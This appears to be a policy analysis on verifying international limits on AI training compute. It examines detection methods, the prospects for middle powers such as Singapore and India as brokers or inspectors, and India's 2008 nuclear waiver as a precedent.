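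To find data centres, satellite analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling towers that would normally serve a much larger building, but a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

A cap of 10^27 is therefore much easier to police than one of 10^24, but it may not stay useful. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so governments would have to lower the cap over time. A cheat could also link several small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become practical. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification will fail first at detecting hidden capacity. They write that nobody can currently rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

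The United States and China have better satellites and larger intelligence services than any middle power, but they lack credibility with other countries. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have difficulty verifying intelligence findings, so if Washington accused Beijing based on an intercepted call, other governments would have to take its word. A neutral team could study commercial satellite images and publish its reasoning. The Nordic seismologists did similar work, but they could use signals that travelled around the world, and a one-megawatt data centre produces nothing comparable.

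A third state could search electricity records, building permits and company registers within its own borders, which would make it harder for either power to hide data centres there. To search in the United States or China, it would need the host's permission, as the commission in Korea did from its hosts.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let any member request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspicious site on another member's territory. But the United States and China would each run their own verification effort. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives other countries a larger role, with a network of national AI safety institutes overseeing audits of developers whose models exceed a compute threshold.

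### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Much of that effort has not yet begun.

| Method | State of readiness in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Makers and owners keep records, but there is no international register | Chips already sold or smuggled |
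| Timing a chip's replies | Feasible with existing technology | Shows only the greatest possible distance |
| On-site inspection | Needs few new tools | Access, and the owner's secrets |
| Power sensors | Meters exist, but the methods of analysis are unproven | Cannot identify the model |
| Network taps | First devices might take months of concentrated work | Nobody has tested them against a determined state |
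| Attestation | Some leading chips have the basic features | New features would take years to spread |
| Satellite images | Reliable above about 10 megawatts | Small or concealed sites |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns against expecting too much from the nuclear comparison, because the inspection system for nuclear material took decades to build and still has gaps. Simpler methods, such as inspections and whistleblower schemes, could start much sooner. A first agreement would probably have to rely on them and set a high cap.

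### The brokerage argument

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more hopeful about middle powers. Nobody, including developers, fully understands how a large model reaches its answers, and companies and governments have reasons to keep secret what they do know. Tran argues that regulators therefore rely on certificates, audits and disclosure rules instead of explanations, and that authority passes to whoever runs these procedures. Because the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's claims, a technically capable state with good connections to both could certify, mediate and translate between their rules.

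Tran convincingly compares AI to medicines, which regulators approve on trial evidence without knowing exactly how each drug works. The extension of this argument to middle powers is weaker. South Korea, one of Tran's cases, won temporary American waivers for its chip factories in China, but its leverage came from memory chips, and it did not certify anything. It is also an American ally. Singapore published a respected AI governance framework in 2019, which industry groups have adopted as a template, but Tran gives no example of Washington or Beijing accepting a Singaporean certificate in place of its own checks. India, the third case, has mainly influenced the language of international principles. Tran acknowledges that the paper does not offer a full causal theory.

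If certification brought such influence, middle powers should be competing to provide it, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that their rules do not reflect calls for independent evaluation of models before release. Private organisations such as METR in the United States and Apollo Research in Britain do much of this evaluation under voluntary arrangements with developers. They report inconsistent access and time limits of days instead of weeks. Authority has partly moved to evaluators, as Tran expected, but they depend on developers' goodwill and are mostly outside non-aligned countries.

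Opacity also matters less for a compute cap than Tran's argument requires, because an inspector can count operations without understanding how a model works. The obstacle is secrecy, and as fingerprints and sealed computing improve, the powers will have less need to trust a certifier. A vaguer rule, such as a ban on releasing unsafe models, would leave much more to the certifier's judgement, but a great power would also be least willing to let a foreigner judge compliance with such a rule. Tran's case is stronger for commercial standards, where a company may want one certificate that several countries accept.

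### Staff, American technology and spies

Few middle powers employ many people who could evaluate a frontier model. This matters less for checking 299 serial numbers, which careful technicians can do, than for designing a test that a developer cannot cheat, which takes a rarer skill. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Britain's AI Security Institute acquired that skill partly by bringing in staff from American developers. A non-aligned state could try the same, but a team of former OpenAI engineers would not reassure the Chinese government. An international body could recruit more widely, as the IAEA does.

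Dependence on American technology is harder to overcome. In June 2026, a temporary US order on two Anthropic models cut off users even in friendly countries, and a Singaporean or Indian evaluator had no right to continued access. Access for safety testing was already narrow, and the same blog post says that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for such testing.

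An agreement could give inspectors a legal right of access, much as Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA overrides Kazakh export bans. The United States would have to write a similar exception into its own law, and could still withdraw it in a crisis. Network taps could partly avoid this problem, because Harack and colleagues think that older chip factories could make them while both sides watched. Singapore has such factories, though foreign companies own the main ones. A neutral data centre for testing large models would still need advanced chips, which are subject to American export law.

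Crypto AG is the best-known case of intelligence services using a neutral country as cover. The Swiss company sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, and Swiss neutrality helped it sell them. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company. They rigged many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in February 2020. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found later that year that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993 and kept it secret.

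Anyone proposing a neutral supplier of verification equipment must explain why this could not happen again. Part of the answer is that most of Crypto's customers lacked the means to find the flaws. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The powers on both sides of an AI agreement could take devices apart, choose at random which copies to install and compare readings from several suppliers. These precautions protect the powers better than they protect smaller countries, which would have to trust equipment they could not examine as thoroughly. With these precautions, a supplier's neutrality by itself would matter little.

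There is also no agreement to verify. Preparatory work can still be worthwhile, as seismologists' work was before the test-ban treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that export enforcement could serve as a trial for the same tools. That would provide money and practice, but China is unlikely to accept as neutral a device that the United States first installed in Malaysia to keep chips out of Chinese hands. A better trial would be a pilot in which China and the United States both inspected one small cluster in a third country, without either having to reveal anything important.

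### Singapore as a convener

Singapore has done more than most countries to bring American and Chinese researchers together. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of more than 100 participants, including people from leading American developers and from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. The conference's organisers looked for research that competitors would want to share because an accident anywhere could hurt them all. Singapore's AI safety institute has also led tests of models in several languages with institutes from other countries.

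This is an achievement for a broker, and it required little of Singapore. The scientists came as individuals, so neither government had to accept a commitment or open a data centre. Governments had set up the seismologists' group in Geneva, which gave it a firmer basis. Singapore's natural next step would be to propose a similar group on AI verification.

It is less likely to be accepted as an inspector, because it has moved closer to Washington on controlled technology without gaining Washington's full trust. It might still host scientific talks for many years, since a host does not have to issue findings against either side.

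### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, as part of their trade consultations, US and Chinese officials held what China's commerce ministry called a first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials had already met in Geneva in 2024, under the Biden administration.

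Xi then visited Washington, where he called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on compute or a way to verify one.

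The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This comes closer to a shared rule than anything else in the talks, but it is one of the hardest rules to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for checking rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of work. An inspector would need access to command systems that no military will open, and an officer who approved every recommendation within a second would still count as involved.

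The rivals have so far talked without a go-between, meeting in each other's countries and using an existing trade channel. They plan to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A third country could be more useful once they discuss something that needs outside evidence. In a Caixin article of 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next consider what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments agreed on a set of tests, they could start by letting each other's experts watch them or asking a third country's institute to repeat a few of them on models that are already public.

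## India between the blocs: nuclear exemption and AI diplomacy

India is the only one of the six states large enough to try several roles at once. In 2026 it held an AI summit whose declaration both the United States and China endorsed, joined an American supply-chain group, hosted Xi Jinping at a BRICS summit and courted American companies seeking sites for data centres. In 2008 it had persuaded the world's nuclear suppliers to make an exception for it.

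### The nuclear waiver

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises a state as a nuclear power only if it tested a weapon before 1967. India could have joined only by giving up nuclear weapons, and it never signed. Its 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear sites under safeguards, exempting the five recognised nuclear powers. India refused to accept safeguards on all its sites, and tested again in May 1998.

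In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a way round this rule. India would open its civil nuclear sites to inspectors and keep its weapons sites closed, and the United States would ask the other suppliers for an exception. The group, which decides by consensus, granted it on 6 September 2008. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had wanted trade to stop if India tested again. They gave way under American pressure, after the Indian foreign minister publicly repeated India's promise not to test.

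| What India promised | What it left open |
|---|---|
| To put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under IAEA safeguards by 2014 | Eight reactors, the fast breeder programme and all weapons sites stayed outside, and India decides whether future reactors are civil |
| To sign an Additional Protocol | India's version gives inspectors much less access than the standard one |
| To continue its moratorium on testing | The moratorium is voluntary, and the waiver does not end automatically after a test |
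| To follow the suppliers' export rules and not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology | Little, since India had already passed an export-control law in 2005 |
| To support a treaty against producing more material for weapons | India could continue production until such a treaty existed |

In return, India could buy fuel and reactors for its safeguarded sites. Its power reactors had been running at roughly half their capacity for lack of uranium, and it soon found suppliers in Russia, France and Kazakhstan. But in 2011 the group barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT, which again excluded India.

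### Did the waiver strengthen the rules?

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal because it brought inspectors into more Indian reactors. India was not going to disarm, and 34 years of restrictions had not stopped it from building weapons. Critics such as Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association replied that India was keeping its weapons and still getting the trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get. They also warned that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs.

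The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India's arsenal grew from 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025. But Pakistan's grew from about 60 to 170 over the same period without a waiver, so the imported fuel doesn't necessarily explain India's increase, though Pakistan may have been responding to India.

The damage to the suppliers' rule is easier to see. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and China agreed to build it two more reactors, arguing that an agreement from before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. The UAE, which had no nuclear weapons, renounced enrichment a year after the waiver to get American nuclear trade, whereas India had kept its enrichment plants and its bombs. The waiver brought real inspections, but India got its terms because Washington wanted a large partner in Asia, and smaller countries could not expect the same.

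China let the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India pass in 2008 but has resisted giving India a seat in the group. When India applied in 2016, China insisted on first settling criteria for all states outside the NPT, which would include Pakistan. India has since joined the three other main export-control groups, and China belongs to none of them. If China were a member of an AI body that decided by consensus, it could keep India out in the same way.

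### The Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth major meeting in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the agenda changed. Bletchley dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier AI and led to national safety institutes. Seoul added voluntary promises from companies, and Paris broadened the agenda to the public interest and access to infrastructure. Delhi, the first host in the developing world, concentrated on spreading AI and using it for development.

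The declaration appeared on 21 February, a day late, with the support of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). More signed later, and the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all signed. Of the six states, only Malaysia is missing from the list. The earlier Bletchley declaration had 28 signatories, according to MeriTalk.

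The text commits its signatories to nothing specific. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about three pages. The signatories "take note" of a charter on wider access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook for training workers, among other things. They also recognise the importance of security, but the text does not limit AI development, require developers to run tests or set out any procedure for verification. Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

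### Pax Silica, Shanghai and BRICS

India joined Pax Silica the same week. It also signed a bilateral AI partnership with the United States, after a year of quarrels over tariffs and over President Trump's role in ending the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, sees a practical exchange in which India needs American computing power and research, while the United States wants Indian engineers, data and customers, as well as new sources of the minerals it depends on China for.

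Raja Mohan also credits Trump with reversing the limits that the AI Diffusion Rule had placed on India. The rule would have capped India's chip imports and barred any large cloud company from placing more than 7 per cent of its AI capacity in any one middle-tier country (Business Today, 2026). But Washington had dropped the rule for every country nine months before India joined Pax Silica, so India could not have won that relief by joining. It may have joined partly to keep it.

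When China opened WAICO to signatures in July, India did not join. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India could become isolated. That seems overstated, since India had just gathered 90 governments behind the Delhi declaration. But unlike the declaration, WAICO has a founding treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai. If it starts writing technical standards that poorer countries adopt, India will have no vote on them.

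As BRICS chair in 2026, India still had to deal with China's proposals. At the Delhi summit in September, Xi offered to lead a BRICS open-source AI community, help members develop and use large language models, and set up a shared cloud platform. Anyone can download and adapt an open-source model, so an Indian company could keep using one even if relations with Beijing broke down. Beijing could much more easily withdraw access to a Chinese-run cloud.

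*China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, describes interest in the Indian press but also worries about security and dependence. Hu Zhiyong, one of the Chinese academics Deng interviewed, thought political mistrust would make concrete projects difficult. His doubt is more telling than the article's general optimism, because a state newspaper had good reason to promote Xi's offer.

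### Has India brokered anything?

According to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026), India used its February summit to propose a path between Washington and Beijing. India's diplomacy would count as brokerage only if it had changed a position held by Washington or Beijing.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that China and India supported. A year later, the United States signed India's Delhi text. American officials had not changed their minds about international regulation of AI, and Raja Mohan notes that they rejected treaty-based approaches. They could easily accept the Delhi text because it respected "national sovereignty" and praised "industry-led voluntary measures". India got the United States to return to a shared document by asking very little of it, which took diplomatic skill but did not change American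 policy.

China had signed at Bletchley and Paris, so its signature in Delhi was not a change either. Xi's offer in September also owed little to India, since China was already promoting open models and had founded WAICO two months earlier. When American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under Trump that month, they used their existing trade talks.

India has been much better at bargaining for itself than at brokering between the two powers. The nuclear waiver changed the policy of 45 governments, but it benefited India, and the United States did most of the persuading. India has advantages that would help it as a broker, since it can invite both powers' leaders and has credibility with poorer countries. But it has not yet brought the two powers a proposal on which they disagree.

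### Data centres for foreign customers

Companies have announced more than $300 billion of data-centre investment in India over the past year, according to Rhodium Group's October 2026 report *Hyperscaler Heaven?*. The central government offers a 20-year tax holiday, and states add concessions on land and power. Google plans a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Reliance has committed about $107 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang fallout is a gift to billionaires Ambani and Adani* (Mukherjee, 2026).

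The hardware is far behind these pledges. At the cost per gigawatt of Stargate UAE's first phase, $300 billion would pay for about 10 gigawatts, enough for around 5 million chips. According to Randolph (2026), in *Global AI*, India had 40,000 AI chips in June 2026 and wanted 100,000 by the end of the year. The 40,000 figure is probably close to the size of the government's subsidised pool and may leave out some private machines, but even several times that number would be a small fraction of 5 million. Some of the pledged money will go into ordinary cloud computing, and much of it may never arrive.

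Sources disagree about whether India is short of computing power. A Just Security article on American export controls, published in the spring, describes Indian firms as desperately short of it. Rhodium Group found in October that domestic capacity was severely underused despite subsidised prices. Both could be true if start-ups want large clusters of the newest chips and the idle capacity consists of small lots of older ones. Rhodium expects foreign customers to use most of the new capacity.

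Electricity is another constraint. India added a record 50 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 it discarded more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar power, 11 per cent of the total, because the grid could not carry it. That averages about 3.7 gigawatts over the quarter, enough on paper for several of the largest AI sites. But a data centre also runs at night, so it would need storage or another source as well as new transmission lines. Developers may need 30 to 40 separate approvals for a single project.

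Local politics could make the terms less generous. States justify their concessions by promising jobs, but data centres employ few people once construction ends. Rhodium expects pressure on state governments to revise the deals if the computers mainly serve foreigners while using local land and water.

### A supercomputer from Abu Dhabi

India has also found a compute host, the UAE, that is willing to build abroad. At the February summit, the Emirati group G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chipmaker Cerebras. The two sides formalised the deal during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Abu Dhabi in May. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) explains that the UAE will pay for the machine, which will use American chips, and that Indian rules will govern it and require its data to stay in India.

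Joshi offers this as an example of a middle way between full independence and reliance on one great power. It gives India a second source of money and expertise, but not of chips, since Cerebras is as subject to American export law as Nvidia. In the terms of the Cray dispute of the 1980s, India now controls the users and the data, but the US government can still block replacement hardware.

The machine will perform 8 exaflops, or 8 million trillion operations a second. If that figure refers to 16-bit numbers, the machine is equivalent to about 8,000 H100 chips and scores 128 million on the measure used in the American rule of November 2026. Renting a tenth of it to Chinese companies would exceed the rule's threshold of 12 million.

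### Why India is not on the list of five

Prokerala's *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the same rule singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for their risk of diversion. India was not on the list. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), an American expert says the four Asian countries on the list had acted as transshipment networks.

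Membership of Pax Silica cannot be the whole reason for India's absence, because Singapore is also a member. India has had fewer chips to divert, with 1.4 per cent of the world's business AI chips according to an industry association quoted by The Tribune. It also has fewer Chinese customers, having restricted Chinese apps and investment since 2020. Brazil is far from the Asian smuggling routes, but TikTok plans a large data centre there, which suggests that Washington was looking at Chinese tenants as well as missing servers. Strategic favour probably helped India too.

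India's absence from the list does not prove good enforcement. An Indian drug company reportedly sold Russia servers with advanced AI chips in 2024. Smugglers have more reason to try India now that chips for South-East Asia need licences, because ordinary buyers in India do not need one. India's idle computing capacity could also attract Chinese developers, as Rhodium Group warned in October, three weeks before the rule appeared.

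The worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies applies in India and closes most of that gap. Morrison Foerster points out that the limit has no minimum share of American content, so an Indian manufacturer cannot escape it by building a few controlled chips into a mostly Indian server. Rentals below the threshold are still lawful, and Indian operators will have the same trouble as Malaysian ones finding out who their customers really are.

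Mukherjee expects Ambani and Adani, who control Reliance and the Adani Group, to become trusted custodians of American technology. This is a plausible business forecast, but if Chinese customers started using Indian data centres on a large scale, Washington could add India to the list as quickly as it added the others.

### How neutral is India?

India and China fought a war over their border in 1962 and still disagree about where it runs. A clash in the Galwan valley in June 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. The two governments agreed on new patrol arrangements in October 2024, and Modi and Xi met in Delhi during the BRICS summit and called their countries partners, not rivals. But with the border still disputed, this thaw is a poor basis for letting either country inspect the other's most valuable computers. India chaired the Vietnam truce commission before the 1962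 war, and China would have much more reason to object to an Indian chair today.

India's dependence on American chips is the other difficulty. Nvidia supplies the main Indian projects, including those of Reliance and the model developer Sarvam, according to Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026). Just Security reports that Indian firms are writing software that can run on older or domestic processors, to protect themselves against changes in American policy. This will reduce their dependence only slowly, since India cannot yet make chips that compete with Nvidia's.

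Rhodium argues that a country cannot be neutral if it hosts foreign computing and sells foreign AI models. This is too strong as a general rule, because Kazakhstan hosts a uranium reserve without taking sides. But India's claim to neutrality is weaker than Kazakhstan's, because American companies will own or use much of India's new computing capacity, while an international body owns the uranium reserve. India's signature on the San Francisco Declaration is also unlikely to help convince Beijing that India is neutral.

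India's interests do not fully match America's. The Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), a paper from a think tank in Bangalore, argues that denying China chips has not stopped it from developing AI, and that India benefits from having several competing AI industries to buy from. Chinese open models appeal to Indian developers who have struggled to build their own from scratch. India's factories also depend on Chinese materials and components, so China can punish India economically for aligning closely with the United States. India therefore has reasons to stay on good terms with both powers, though it remains dependent on each.

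If the United States and China ever limited computing power, they would probably be more interested in inspecting Indian data centres than in using Indian inspectors in their own. India would want to negotiate its own terms, as it did in the 2008 nuclear deal, when it chose which reactors to declare as civil and inspectors stayed out of the rest. A similar division for data centres would defeat a cap on training, because an operator could move the forbidden work to an undeclared site, and chips are much easier to move than reactors.
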